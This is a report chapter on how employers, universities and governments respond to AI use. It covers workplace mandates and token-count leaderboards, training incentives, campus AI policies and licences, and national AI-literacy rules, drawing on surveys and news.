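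The survey also counts only people who were still out of work. If AI users and non-users lost their jobs equally often but users found new ones faster, non-users would still make up more of the unemployed. In that case, employers would be favouring AI users when hiring but not when choosing whom to dismiss.

Only 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the main reason they lost their jobs, while many mentioned restructuring or cost-cutting. Employers, by contrast, cited AI for about 40% of the job cuts they announced in May 2026, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas published in The Spokesman-Review. Workers may not know why their employer chose to restructure, and employers may prefer to attribute job cuts to new technology rather than admit to weak sales.

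The Danish records avoid some of these problems because they follow people over time. Humlum and Vestergaard tracked workers who had been at a workplace before chatbots arrived, including those who later left. Workers whose employers later encouraged chatbots lost no more hours of work than other workers in the study. But the study's comparison of individual users with non-users includes only people who still held jobs in the 11 exposed occupations in June 2024, so it misses any non-users who had already lost their jobs.

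That comparison does show AI users moving into new occupations more often. By December 2024, they had increased their hours in their current occupation by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users. The pattern was strongest in IT support, followed by office work, where people can often choose their own tools and don't need a particular degree. A chatbot may have helped these workers do jobs they lacked experience in, or they may have started using one because the job was new to them.

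The earnings of AI users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. This fits the idea that work goes to people who use AI, but people often change occupation for better pay anyway. Comparing them with non-users who changed occupation would show more clearly whether AI use explains the faster growth.

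## How employers respond: requirements, usage targets and training

Employers can spread AI use themselves, without relying on competition between colleagues. They can allow the tools, recommend them, teach them or require them. The table sorts these responses roughly by how much a worker risks by not using AI.

| Response | What a worker risks by not using AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Nothing from the employer | 21% of Danish workers in exposed occupations, late 2024 |
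| Encouragement | A manager's disapproval, at most | 43% of the same workers |
| Training | Missing what colleagues learn | 30% of the same workers had taken a course |
| Hiring criteria | Not getting a job, or not getting an extra colleague | Shopify |
| Usage targets | Having to explain a low count | Amazon |
| Review scores | A lower rating or bonus | Meta |
| Dismissal | The job | Coinbase |

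The Danish figures come from a survey that Humlum and Vestergaard linked to earnings records. Only about 6% of the workers surveyed had an employer who banned AI tools. Training makes AI easier to use but doesn't force anyone to use it, and employers can combine it with any of the other responses. Usage targets, review scores and the threat of dismissal are AI mandates, because workers can be penalized for ignoring them.

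### What became of the mandates

Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told employees in a 2025 memo that embracing AI was "a baseline expectation". Before hiring, teams had to show why AI could not do the work. By September 2026 Lütke was criticizing how people used AI, though not the expectation that they use it. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports his complaint about "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that colleagues then have to review.

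*Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that Amazon wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. An unofficial leaderboard, Kirorank, ranked staff by their activity on the company's AI platform for developers. Amazon closed the leaderboard in May 2026, after some employees gave AI agents needless tasks to climb it. In October the company published a memo in which Terk Terkowitz, one of its senior engineers, called token counts and similar measures "deeply flawed". Engineers whose work does not benefit from AI should explain why to their managers, and Terkowitz called such a result "a finding, not a failing". Amazon still considers the measures appropriate when engineers think about their careers, but the memo does not specify whether they affect formal reviews or promotions.

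Meta made AI part of its performance reviews. In 2025 its head of personnel told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" for 2026 (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). By September 2026 the company had partly reversed course. *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* (Pearl, 2026) relays reports that token counts and AI dashboards no longer matter in engineers' reviews, and that new guidance accepts results achieved with "AI or other means". Some employees were relieved. But Meta was also encouraging them to try Hatch, its new AI agent, and some feared that layoffs would follow if it worked well.

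Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said on the podcast *Cheeky Pint* in August 2025 that he had given engineers a week to start using AI coding tools. He called those who had not done so to a Saturday meeting and fired the ones without a good reason. He admitted that this was heavy-handed. A month later Julie Sweet, chief executive of the consulting firm Accenture, told investors that the firm was letting go of people it did not think it could retrain.

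By mid-2026 several large companies were limiting AI use instead of rewarding it. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) names AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart, and attributes the change to rising bills. Microsoft also set budgets for its engineers and told them that maximum use was not the goal, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*. A consultant quoted in ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) gives the example of a company that spends $200 a month on each of its 20,000 developers, or $4 million a month in total. She reports that her clients' token costs have been doubling almost every other month.

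These companies continue to expect their staff to use AI. Microsoft still describes itself as "AI-first", and Amazon has kept its target. But they are unusual employers, with many programmers and, in several cases, AI products to sell, so their rules are a poor guide to what an accountant in a small firm has to do.

### What a token count measures

In early 2026 a Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that tracked how many tokens the company's more than 85,000 employees used. A token is a short piece of text, about three-quarters of a word on average, that an AI model reads or writes. The leaderboard listed the top 250 users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Munis reports that the total exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, which is about 700 million per employee.

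The top user reached 281 billion tokens, roughly 400 times the average. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 1,600 years to read that much. This use wasn't necessarily wasteful, because an agent working on a large program may reread the same files at every step, and nobody has to check each reading. But some employees ran agents for hours just to raise their totals.

At $5 per million tokens, the price Munis uses for the model Claude Opus 4.6, the top user's tokens would have cost Meta $1.4 million and the whole company's $300 million. The true bill could be quite different, since Anthropic charges less for text a model rereads and more for text it writes. 张 reports in *Meta从“催着用AI”变“管着用AI”，扎克伯格承认犯错*, a Chinese article about internal Meta memos, that the company expected to spend billions of dollars on its own AI use in 2026 and planned to introduce token budgets in 2027.

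The employee who built the leaderboard took it down two days after the press reported on it, saying it was "meant to be a fun way for people to look at tokens". A place in the top 250 depended on using more tokens than other employees, so if every employee had used twice as many, the ranking would have stayed the same and Meta's bill would have doubled.

Fortune (2026) connects such behaviour with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Suppose one engineer fixes 20 faults a month with 40 million tokens, and her colleague fixes 10 with 10 million. Their manager notices that heavy users fix more faults and asks everyone to use 40 million tokens. The colleague has an agent summarise old files overnight, reaches the target and still fixes 10 faults. The token count no longer helps the manager tell the two apart. At $5 per million tokens,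 the firm also pays $150 a month for the extra 30 million tokens, spent on summaries nobody reads. A firm with 20,000 such engineers would pay $3 million a month.

Amazon defends its measures by saying that they have correlated well with results. Even if they have, that doesn't show that raising a low count would improve results. Productive teams may use more AI because they have more work to give it, and a correlation that existed before a target was set can disappear once people try to meet the target. Terkowitz partly allows for this by advising managers to ask why the lightest users find AI unhelpful and to check whether the heaviest users deliver more. Amazon has also adopted a measure that tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. This should be harder to inflate than a token count if someone checks that the code is useful.

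Employees can come to treat a count of their AI use as a target even if their employer promises to ignore it. Amazon told employees that their token use would not affect their reviews, but several still worried that managers were watching, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools. Their worry was reasonable, because a manager who has seen an employee at the bottom of a usage list may find it hard to forget that when choosing whom to promote.

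Inflated use also wastes colleagues' time. An employee can have AI turn three sentences into a four-page memo in one minute. If twelve people then spend five minutes each looking for the point, the memo takes an hour of their time, but the token count measures only the sender's AI use. Lütke was describing the same problem when he complained about slop grenades.

### Pretending to use AI

In a 2025 poll by the recruitment firm Howdy.com, about one in six US workers said they sometimes pretended to use AI at work. The figure is weak evidence, because a recruitment firm benefits from striking numbers and "pretending" could mean anything from lying in a performance review to nodding along in a meeting. It also doesn't show how often people pretended, or whether their employers required them to use AI.

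Pretending to use AI tools differs from what happened at Meta and Amazon, where employees did run the tools, but on pointless work. A software log would expose an employee who only pretends, but not one who gives an agent a useless task. An employer who responds to pretence by counting logins may therefore lead employees to run useless tasks instead, which costs money.

Both kinds of false use can mislead people who are deciding whether to adopt AI. An honest employee who hears that nine of her ten colleagues use the assistant every day may feel she is falling behind, even if three of the nine are pretending. The employer may renew a contract for software that few people need, or cut jobs because it believes staff now work faster.

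### What encouragement does

Most employers who want their staff to use AI probably just encourage it. Humlum and Vestergaard provide the best evidence on the effect of encouragement. They used their late-2024 survey to compare people in the same occupation who were similar in age, sex and experience.

| Use of AI chatbots for work | Employer does not encourage it | Employer encourages it |
|---|---|---|
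| Has used them | 47% | 83% |
| Uses them daily | 8% | 21% |

Nearly half of the workers whose employers did not encourage chatbot use had tried chatbots. Among workers whose employers did encourage it, the share was almost twice as high, and the share of daily users was more than two and a half times as high.

Encouragement may not explain the whole difference, since employers chose their own policies. A firm might recommend chatbots because many of its staff already use them. Keen users may also prefer to work for such a firm, or be more likely to remember an email about AI.

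Humlum and Vestergaard tested several of these possibilities. Their results held up when they compared firms of similar age, size and productivity, and workers with similar tasks. The results also held up when they used coworkers' accounts of the employer's policy instead of the worker's own, so selective memory is unlikely to explain much. The firm characteristics in their data account for only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations, so firms with similar characteristics often have different policies.

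But official records don't measure how enthusiastic a firm's managers and staff were beforehand, so the gap of 36 percentage points probably overstates the effect of encouragement. If half of the gap came from such differences, encouragement would still add 18 points. Humlum and Vestergaard also cite an experiment by Dillon and others that offered Microsoft Copilot to randomly chosen workers. Whether those workers used it depended largely on the firm they worked for. This supports the idea that employers influence use, though it doesn't identify which of their actions do so.

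Users whose employers encouraged chatbots were also 10% to 40% more likely to report benefits or reported larger ones, depending on the benefit. This is surprising because encouragement should bring in people who had seen little use for chatbots, which would normally lower the average. One explanation is that employers who encourage chatbots also provide training and better tools. About 38% of firms had their own chatbots, often versions of ChatGPT adapted to their needs. Workers may also have felt obliged to report benefits from something their boss recommended.

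The benefit depended heavily on the job. Marketing professionals whose employers encouraged chatbots saved an estimated 6.8% of their working time, while teachers whose schools did not encourage them saved 0.6%. The typical user opened a chatbot only every third or fourth day, so a rule requiring daily use would have made many of these people look for tasks to give the chatbot. Newer agents can do far more work, so the right amount of use is probably higher now, but it must still differ for software developers and teachers.

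These results are about encouraging AI use, not requiring it. Adding a penalty could persuade the remaining 17% to try AI, but many of them may do work that it doesn't help. The Microsoft records suggest that peers and managers already influence adoption, so an employer may be able to persuade some of the others without a rule.

### How much training employers provide

Employers encourage workers to use AI more often than they train them to use it. In the Danish survey, 43% of workers had an employer who encouraged them to use chatbots, but only 30% had taken a course on using them, so at least three in ten of the encouraged workers had not taken one. Employers organised most of the courses. Humlum and Vestergaard found that training was particularly effective at raising adoption, though here too employers had chosen whom to train.

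Workers without a training course have to learn from colleagues or teach themselves, which may be why some respondents to Resume Now's poll felt pressure to learn AI in their own time.

Employers may train their staff too little because they underestimate how much AI will change the work. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) tested this idea with 1,736 German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025. Half of their firms had nine or fewer employees. The advisers estimated the share of core tasks that software could already do in four jobs, from tax clerk to auditor. Three-quarters of them, chosen at random, then saw some or all of their estimates next to those from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency.

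The institute's estimates were 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. More than 99% of the respondents had guessed too low for clerks. Those who saw the figures for all four jobs raised their own estimates by 9 to 13 percentage points on average.

Brüll and colleagues estimate that a change of this size raised the share of firms planning further training by about 5 percentage points, from 76%. Assuming no firm dropped its plans, about one in five of the firms that had not planned any training decided to plan some. Plans for specialised training, such as technical courses and certificates, rose by only 1.7 points.

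The random assignment makes it likely that the information caused the change, but the change was only in firms' plans. A tax adviser who has just learned that she underestimated automation may think "more training" is the sensible answer and then never book a course. A firm could also count as planning to train if it meant to send one person out of nine, so the 76% is not comparable with the share of workers who have received training. The institute's figures covered automation in general, including ordinary accounting software, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of news about generative AI.

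Still, the information did not lead employers to plan noticeably more dismissals or less hiring. It raised expected profit growth by 2.6 points and expected wage growth by only 0.3. These employers hoped to retain their clerks, teach them new tools and keep most of the gain. Tax clerks were scarce in Germany, which gave firms a reason to train the ones they had. Employers with many applicants for each vacancy might react differently.

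### Why employers may leave the learning to workers

Economists have long suspected that firms invest too little in skills that workers can take elsewhere. Gary Becker explained the problem in *Human Capital* (1964) by distinguishing general skills, useful to many employers, from skills useful only to one.

Suppose training an analyst to use AI agents costs an insurer £400, including her time away from work. She then produces £1,000 more a year for two years, until new tools make the training worthless, for a net gain of £1,600. But if rival insurers can see her skill, they will offer her up to £1,000 a year more. Her employer must match the offer or lose her, and either way doesn't recover the £400. Becker concluded that workers would have to pay for general training themselves, through fees, lower wages or their own time.

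Employers do pay for some general training, however. In *Why Do Firms Train?* (1998), a study of German apprenticeships, Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argued that other employers offer a worker less than she is worth because they know less about her ability than her current employer does. If rivals can't tell how well the analyst directs agents and would pay her only £200 more a year, her employer can match that and keep £800 of the yearly gain. This covers the cost of the course in six months, so the employer will train her if it expects her to stay longer than that.

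AI user skills seem to be general, since a person who can check an agent's work at one insurer can do so at another, but hard for other employers to see. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that only 3% to 7% of the productivity gains from chatbots reached Danish workers as higher earnings. Employers who keep so much of the gain have a reason to train their staff, so the fear that rivals will poach trained workers cannot fully explain why many don't.

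Some employers may expect too little return from training, since chatbots saved the average Danish user little time. A firm may also not want to pay for a course on a tool it will replace next year. It has more reason to teach its own system. Training on the insurer's internal claims assistant, for example, is of little use to a rival, so no rival will offer the analyst more pay for it.

Workers' fear of falling behind can save employers the cost of training. If an analyst at an insurance company practises with AI tools in the evenings because she is afraid a colleague will get the next promotion, the company gains a better analyst without paying for a course. But this may be a poor way for the staff as a group to learn. Forty people may each spend several evenings working out what a colleague could have shown them all in an hour, and those with children or a second job will have fewer evenings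 to spend.

### The case for and against mandates

Employers who impose mandates can argue that voluntary learning comes too late, because workers with urgent targets keep putting it off. One person quoted by Fortune argues that most people won't change their behaviour or try something new without an incentive. A mandate also makes it easier for workers to justify to their manager the time they spend learning, at least if the manager lowers other targets during that time.

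A mandate might also protect people who, like the freelancers in Almog's experiment, hold back from using AI when others can see them do it. If everyone has to use the tool, nobody stands out for using it. The ice hockey players who wanted helmets but didn't wear them hoped for a rule requiring them for a similar reason.

Employers have reason to measure use, too, because the results of good engineering may take months to appear and many other things affect them. The Amazon memo gives this as the reason for relying on token counts and tool adoption, and adds that teams and individuals who don't adopt AI are "falling behind". Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens but was five to ten times as productive, and advised, "Keep doing it. No limit." 张 reports that in April Bosworth also warned staff against using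 AI for its own sake.

An exceptional engineer's choice to use AI heavily is weak evidence for requiring everyone to do the same. Employees who use it less may know something about their work that a chief executive doesn't. If AI makes a lawyer's first drafts worse, for example, a usage target will either lower the quality of her work or lead her to ask the tool pointless questions to meet the target. Dismissing people for not using AI adds another problem, because people explore new tools more readily when they feel safe, and a frightened employee is unlikely to tell her boss that an expensive new tool doesn't work.

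Mandates also make it harder for employers to tell where AI tools help. When use is voluntary, an employer can learn this from differences between departments, such as a claims department that uses an assistant every day and a legal department that has dropped it. When both departments have to use it, the employer must measure the quality and speed of their work directly, a difficult task that counting usage was meant to avoid.

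No experiment has compared a mandate with encouragement and training. Meta's retreat and Amazon's closure of its leaderboard are evidence against rewarding the quantity of use, but not necessarily against requiring people to try a tool. An employer could require everyone to spend two paid days learning to use an assistant on their own tasks, then let them stop using it if they can explain why it doesn't help. This would overcome the tendency to put off learning, without giving anyone a reason to inflate their usage by running an agent overnight. To test whether the requirement helps, the employer could impose it in randomly chosen departments, make the same two days optional in the others, and compare the quality of their work six months later.

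## How schools, universities and governments respond

Employers can reward AI use or penalise people who avoid it. Schools and universities can also change how students compete, because they set and mark the assignments. They have four main policy options, and many combine them.

| Policy | What it does to a student who fears falling behind |
|---|---|
| Forbid AI | Reassures her if she trusts her classmates to obey, and worries her more if she doesn't |
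| Leave it to each teacher | Makes her work out a new rule in every course and guess how others read it |
| Provide a tool for everyone | Ends her worry that others have a better tool, but makes it likelier that they all use one |
| Require AI skills of everyone | Gives her the chance to learn, but no lead over classmates and no way to opt out |

### What each policy does to the race

Whether a ban helps depends on how many students expect the others to break it. In the worked example with c = 8, a student gains 2 points of well-being by using AI when nobody else does, and 12 when everybody else does. Suppose the university forbids AI and catches one user in 20, and the punishment lowers that student's well-being by 100 points, for an expected penalty of 5. A student who breaks the ban then ends up 3 points worse off if everyone else obeys it, but 7 points better off if everyone else uses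 AI, so the ban holds in the first case and fails in the second. Students gain from breaking the ban once more than 30% of the class uses AI.

A ban that every student ignores leaves them worse off than no ban. Each student still loses 8 points in skill, and the added risk of punishment lowers the total from −8 to −13. A student who obeys the ban while the rest use AI ends at −20. The university would have to catch about one user in eight to persuade her classmates to stop.

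When each teacher sets the rules on AI, a programming lecturer can allow it and a writing tutor can forbid it. This is sensible if AI helps with some kinds of learning and harms others. But a student whose history tutor forbids AI may end up with a lower average than a friend whose tutor allows it, and scholarship committees and employers compare students across courses. If a teacher's rule is unclear, a cautious student will avoid AI while a bolder classmate uses it and gets ahead.

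Giving everyone the same tool stops students competing over who can pay for the best one, but they may start competing through their use of it. In the class with c = 15, students leave AI alone until they believe that more than half of the others use it. They could come to believe this after an email announces that the whole university now has an account. But a university that supplies the tool can choose one that does less harm. If everyone used a tutor that lowered c from 15 to 5, each student would end at −5 instead of −15.

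When a university requires all its students to learn AI tools, none of them gains an advantage over the others, so each is left with only the direct benefits and harms of using AI. If the harms are greater, a good course could reverse that by teaching students to get more out of the tools, or to use them without giving up the practice they need. A poor course would only force students to compete. In either case, being able to use AI won't set graduates apart from their classmates, though it may set them apart from graduates of other universities.

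### Mixed signals

*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports that 37% of the British undergraduates HEPI surveyed in December 2025 agreed that their institution encouraged them to use AI, while 36% disagreed. The split may reflect differences between lecturers as well as between universities. Two students at the same university could answer differently because one has a lecturer who demonstrates ChatGPT and the other has one who warns against it.

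In some places, students also receive more encouragement to use AI than teaching in how to use it. Most of the students considered AI skills essential, but only 48% felt that teaching staff were helping them develop those skills for their careers. The share who said their institution provided AI tools rose from 9% in 2024 to 23% in 2025 and 38% in 2026, but half of the students thought it should. Many named ChatGPT as the tool they had received, though some may have meant the free version, which they could have used anyway. Kortext, a company that sells AI study tools to universities, sponsored the survey.

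American students seem to hear more about the rules for AI than about how to use it. In St. Olaf College's *2026 Generative AI Use and Perceptions Student Survey* (2026), 90% of students said their professors often included an AI policy in the syllabus, but only 39% said they often gave guidance on using AI in an assignment. Students may therefore know which uses could get them into trouble but not how to check an AI tool's answer.

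Rules on AI use are becoming more specific. Igor Chirikov, an education researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, used a language model to analyse 31,692 syllabuses written between 2021 and 2025 at a large public university in Texas. Times Higher Education's *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds* (2026) reports that the strict rules that followed ChatGPT's release had eased by autumn 2025 in every field except the arts and humanities. The share of syllabuses that included a request for students to acknowledge AI use rose from 1% in early 2023 to 29%.

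| Task mentioned in the AI policy | Policies that forbid AI for it |
|---|---|
| Drafting or revising | 79% |
| Reasoning and problem-solving | 65% |
| Coding and technical work | 20% |
| Editing or proofreading | 17% |

These instructors mostly forbid AI where it would do the thinking the course is meant to teach. That fits the evidence from learning trials better than a total ban would. But a rule that allows editing and forbids revising is hard to enforce, and two honest students could disagree about where editing ends and revising begins.

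### Whether rules change behaviour

Middlebury College has no college-wide AI policy, so departments and instructors set their own. Contractor and Reyes asked students there about four possible rules, ranging from a ban to free use. The students expected to use AI far less under a ban than under free use.

| Rule in the class | Students likely or extremely likely to use AI |
|---|---|
| Free use | 52.5% |
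| No explicit policy | 42.2% |
| Use allowed with citation | 40.9% |
| Ban | 13.3% |

Saying nothing about AI would deter about as many students from using it as requiring them to cite it. An instructor who avoids the subject to stay neutral may therefore discourage cautious students while leaving the others free to do as they like. In the same survey, 19.0% of students found the AI rules in their courses unclear, and only 31.4% knew how to cite AI. Just 10.0% knew that the college gave them free access to Microsoft Copilot.

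The students rated all four rules together, which may have led them to exaggerate the differences. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Carvajal and others that avoids this problem by showing each student only one rule, chosen at random. In that study, a ban lowered intended use by 20.7 percentage points among men and 37.2 points among women. If students act as they say they will, a ban gives an advantage to those more willing to break it, who are more often men.

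Some evidence suggests that bans are becoming less effective. In HEPI's survey, 21% of students said that a ban or discouragement by their institution made them less likely to use AI, down from 31% a year earlier. Stephenson and Armstrong suggest that fewer institutions may be discouraging AI use. Encouragement seems to matter even less to students, since only 14% named it as a reason for using AI, the same share that named other students' use.

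A teacher's attitude may have more influence than an institution's. *Integrating AI in College Education* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a medical imaging course at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in spring 2024. Two instructors taught separate sections of 36 and 34 students, using the same syllabus, textbook and exam questions. Any student could claim back the cost of one month of paid ChatGPT. One instructor promoted ChatGPT in class, while the other more often warned about its risks. In a survey after an exam, 87.5% of students in the first instructor's section said they used it, compared with 38.2% in the other section.

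Chance is unlikely to produce a 49-point gap, even in classes this small. But the researchers did not assign students to the sections at random, and the instructors may have differed in other ways, such as how much homework help they gave in person. Many students were also still unsure about the tools at the time. More than half of those who didn't use ChatGPT doubted its accuracy. A warning about errors would probably persuade fewer students now, because the tools make fewer errors and most students have already used them.

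The comparison also doesn't show whether students trusted their teacher's judgement, stopped worrying about being accused of cheating, or feared being left behind by the rest of the class. When an instructor praises the tool to thirty students together, each has reason to expect that the others will try it.

### Requirements at Ohio State and elsewhere

Ohio State University requires every undergraduate from the class of 2029 onwards to become "AI fluent" before graduating. Its *AI Fluency* page lists six things they should learn. Students have to explain basic concepts such as machine learning, explore what AI can and can't do in their field, and judge how the quality of an input affects the output. They must also use AI tools for a task in their field and check the results, design a new application, and consider its ethical, legal and environmental consequences. These are mostly AI user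 skills. Using AI tools and checking the results comes closest to what the cargo-bike analyst needed to catch the wrong sales figure.

Each college fits these aims into its own degrees. According to Ohio State University's *Ohio State’s colleges advance AI Fluency roadmaps for undergraduates* (2026), the plans will eventually reach nearly 53,000 students without adding credits or time to a degree. Students learn the basics in a compulsory first-year seminar. They then apply AI in their own subject and often finish with a project that uses it. Keeping the number of credits the same avoids extra cost to students, but the new material has to replace something else in the courses that teach it.

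Ohio State University's AI fluency requirement doesn't stop a lecturer from keeping AI out of a course. The university's *AI Fluency at Ohio State* (2025), a newsletter for staff, promised instructors "broad latitude", and the university's *AI Fluency for Students* explains that some courses leave AI out on purpose. In Axios' *Ohio State preps for an AI-driven future* (2025), university leaders said they were encouraging staff to use AI but not requiring it. A student may therefore have to learn AI for her degree and avoid it in some of her courses. This is reasonable if each lecturer explains the reason for the rule.

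Ohio State University's *2025-2026 AI Fluency Roadmap Report* shows that by July 2026 all 12 colleges with undergraduate programmes had drawn up plans, and the university had trained 160 instructors to teach the new first-year material. These figures measure effort. University researchers also studied students' progress, but the report doesn't give their findings. Shillcock (2025) reported in *Study shows AI's negative effects* that Ohio State launched the plan without first studying how AI affects learning. The first students under the requirement won't graduate until 2029, so nobody yet knows how they will fare in the job market.

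Vesperini (2026), in *IU, Purdue add AI requirements to curriculum ahead of new school year*, reports that Indiana University Bloomington and Purdue University now also require AI courses to prepare students for work. Universities compete for applicants, and a worried applicant may prefer a university that promises AI skills. Ohio State has advertised itself as "the only university in the country embedding AI across every major". If every rival does the same, that advantage will disappear, and the value of the requirement will depend on what students learn from it.

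### System-wide licences in California

California State University, the largest public system of four-year colleges in the United States, provides its students and staff with ChatGPT Edu, a version of ChatGPT for universities. 凤凰网's *美国大学AI实验* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes a $16.9 million agreement from February 2025 that covered more than 500,000 people. In 2026 the university renewed the contract for three years at $13 million a year, or roughly $25 per person per year. A personal subscription typically costs $20 a month, though it doesn't include the same features.

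The university's argument for the licence is about falling behind. LAist's *Cal State goes all in on AI* (2026) describes the licence as a bet that AI will transform the workplace and that students need to learn it before they graduate. It also reports that some job-seeking students were sceptical. Faculty objected in a petition that, apart from privacy and security, the licensed version hardly differed from the free one. *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (Hyson, 2026) reported in October that students at San Diego State University were protesting against the contract.

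If the petitioners are right about the product, the licence mainly changes what students believe about each other. A student who hears that all her classmates have an official account may feel more pressure to use AI, even if the account does nothing the free version can't. The licence's privacy protection still has some value, particularly for students who upload their own work.

Cal State surveyed students across all its campuses in 2025, and 63.9% at least somewhat agreed that AI had improved their learning experience at the university, according to Contractor and Reyes. Students at colleges without such a licence give similar answers, and most students could have used free tools anyway. Students' opinions are also a poor guide to how much they learn, as the Turkish trial showed.

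The University of California left decisions about AI to its campuses and teachers for longer. *CSU went all-in on AI* (Farzan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the university had no system-wide AI product and no mandatory rules, and that students and faculty described AI use there as "all over the place". Two months later, the university agreed to pay OpenAI $1.2 million in a deal that includes ChatGPT Edu for all students and faculty. Faculty members called the deal unwise, according to LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026).

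A university can also require training before giving access to AI tools. The University of Colorado Colorado Springs gives people an account only after they complete a course in AI literacy, the knowledge needed to use AI sensibly and judge its results. Instructors there still decide whether and how students may use AI in their courses, according to aiX Weekly's *AI in Higher Education* (2026). Even a short course can improve how students ask for help, as it did in the Toronto trial, though it may need repeating.

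### What governments ask of schools and employers

Governments use the same four policies, but few can decide what happens in an individual classroom. Ohio requires school districts to have an AI policy but doesn't specify what the policy should be. *How are central Ohio school districts implementing the state's AI policy requirement?* (Haq, 2026) found that each district was applying the requirement in its own way. Two pupils who later compete for the same university place could therefore have learned under opposite rules.

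Estonia chose to provide AI tools nationally through AI Leap, a partnership between the state and private companies. The programme set out to give the tools to about 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades from September 2025, and to train about 3,000 teachers. It planned to add vocational schools and new pupils in 2026. Because the programme is meant to cover whole year groups, a pupil in a small town should get the same tool as one in Tallinn. These figures show how many people the programme reaches, not whether they learn more.

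Beijing told its primary and secondary schools to teach at least eight hours of AI a year from autumn 2025. That is about 12 minutes a week over a 40-week school year, enough to explain what AI is but hardly enough for pupils to become skilled with it. China's national guidelines, also issued in 2025, bar primary pupils from using open-ended text generators on their own. This limit may affect the pressure to keep up more than the lessons do, because it applies to everyone in the class, although schools can't enforce it at home.

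In the United States, an executive order of 23 April 2025 on AI education for young people set up a White House task force and a national student competition. It also told federal agencies to favour AI in teacher-training grants and to promote apprenticeships. It could not make AI lessons compulsory because states and school districts control what schools teach, so the federal government influences them mainly through funding. In January 2026 the Department of Education announced $169 million in grants to support responsible use of AI on college campuses (The Washington Times, 2026).

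The British government has concentrated on people already at work. In June 2025 it announced a plan with technology companies to train 7.5 million workers in AI skills by 2030, and in January 2026 it raised the target to 10 million. The government could reach this number with very short courses, because an office worker who watches an introduction to chatbots would count the same as a claims handler who spends two weeks learning to supervise an AI agent.

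Other measures define or test AI literacy rather than teach it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the European Commission published a draft AI literacy framework for schools in May 2025, with a final version due in 2026. It divides the subject into engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. The OECD also plans to include media and AI literacy in its PISA tests of 15-year-olds in 2029. If countries can compare their results, governments may fear falling behind each other, and schools may start to prepare pupils for the test.

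The European Union went further by placing a duty on employers. Under Article 4 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, organisations that provide or use AI systems must take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The measures should suit people's knowledge and the setting they use AI in, so a hospital would have to train radiologists and receptionists differently. The article doesn't prescribe a course or a certificate, or require anyone to use AI.

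In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the article so that companies would no longer have to ensure AI literacy, and member states and the Commission would encourage it instead. A bakery with six employees, for example, would not have to decide what level of literacy is "sufficient" for using its ordering software. The change would also remove one of the few rules that make employers, rather than workers, responsible for the learning. Employers often leave workers to teach themselves, so losing the rule could matter most to staff with little free time.

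### The companies that supply the lessons

AI companies sell tools to universities and also help pay for the teaching. Florida State University, which has adopted Google's Gemini for Education, says the company has committed $1 billion over three years to education in the United States, including AI literacy programmes. Google supplies Ohio State with AI tools and, through the course platform Coursera, some of the lessons on how to use them (Ohio State University, 2026). WYSU's *Google to join Ohio State University's Innovation District with on-campus space* (2026) reports that the company will also have a space on campus. In August 2025 California's governor announced that Adobe, Google, IBM and Microsoft would give the state's schools and colleges free AI resources.

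This help is valuable to a college that can't afford its own course. Google's engineers know their product well, and much of what a student learns about checking Gemini's answers will apply to Claude or ChatGPT. But a company that earns money when people use its product has little reason to teach students when not to use it. It also benefits if they keep using the product after they graduate.

Similar caution applies to the companies' certificates, because recruiters in the CV experiment gave them no more weight than a plain list of AI skills. A university can accept the free lessons and still decide what to test. Ohio State's aims include weighing AI's limitations and environmental effects, which its own staff are better placed to teach than a supplier.

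### The case for shared limits

A student can't escape a wasteful race by limiting only their own AI use, but a limit on everyone would let all students keep their skills without changing who is ahead. Many parents in the experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues wanted such a limit even though they would pay for the tool.

The case is stronger if ordinary AI use harms learning outside short trials. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied ten years of records of students working on mathematics problems. They found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on the problems and the knowledge they built. The records reflect what students do outside experiments, but other changes over the same years, such as the pandemic, make it harder to isolate the effect of AI. Several of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, an educational publisher.

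The main objection to banning AI is that universities can't enforce a ban when students work at home. Chirikov told Times Higher Education that outright bans tend not to last, possibly for this reason. Trying to enforce a ban also hurts innocent students. One student in HEPI's survey described a "constant worry" that detection software would flag essays written without AI. Students who obey a ban can also lose out to classmates who secretly use AI, as some Middlebury students complained.

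A ban can also take help and practice away from the students who have the least. A third of the students in HEPI's survey had no experience of AI from school. If their university also bans it, they will have to learn it on their own, while classmates with knowledgeable parents or friends can practise at home. Contractor and Reyes add that if the learning gains students report are real, a blanket ban could most harm the students who would benefit most from extra explanations.

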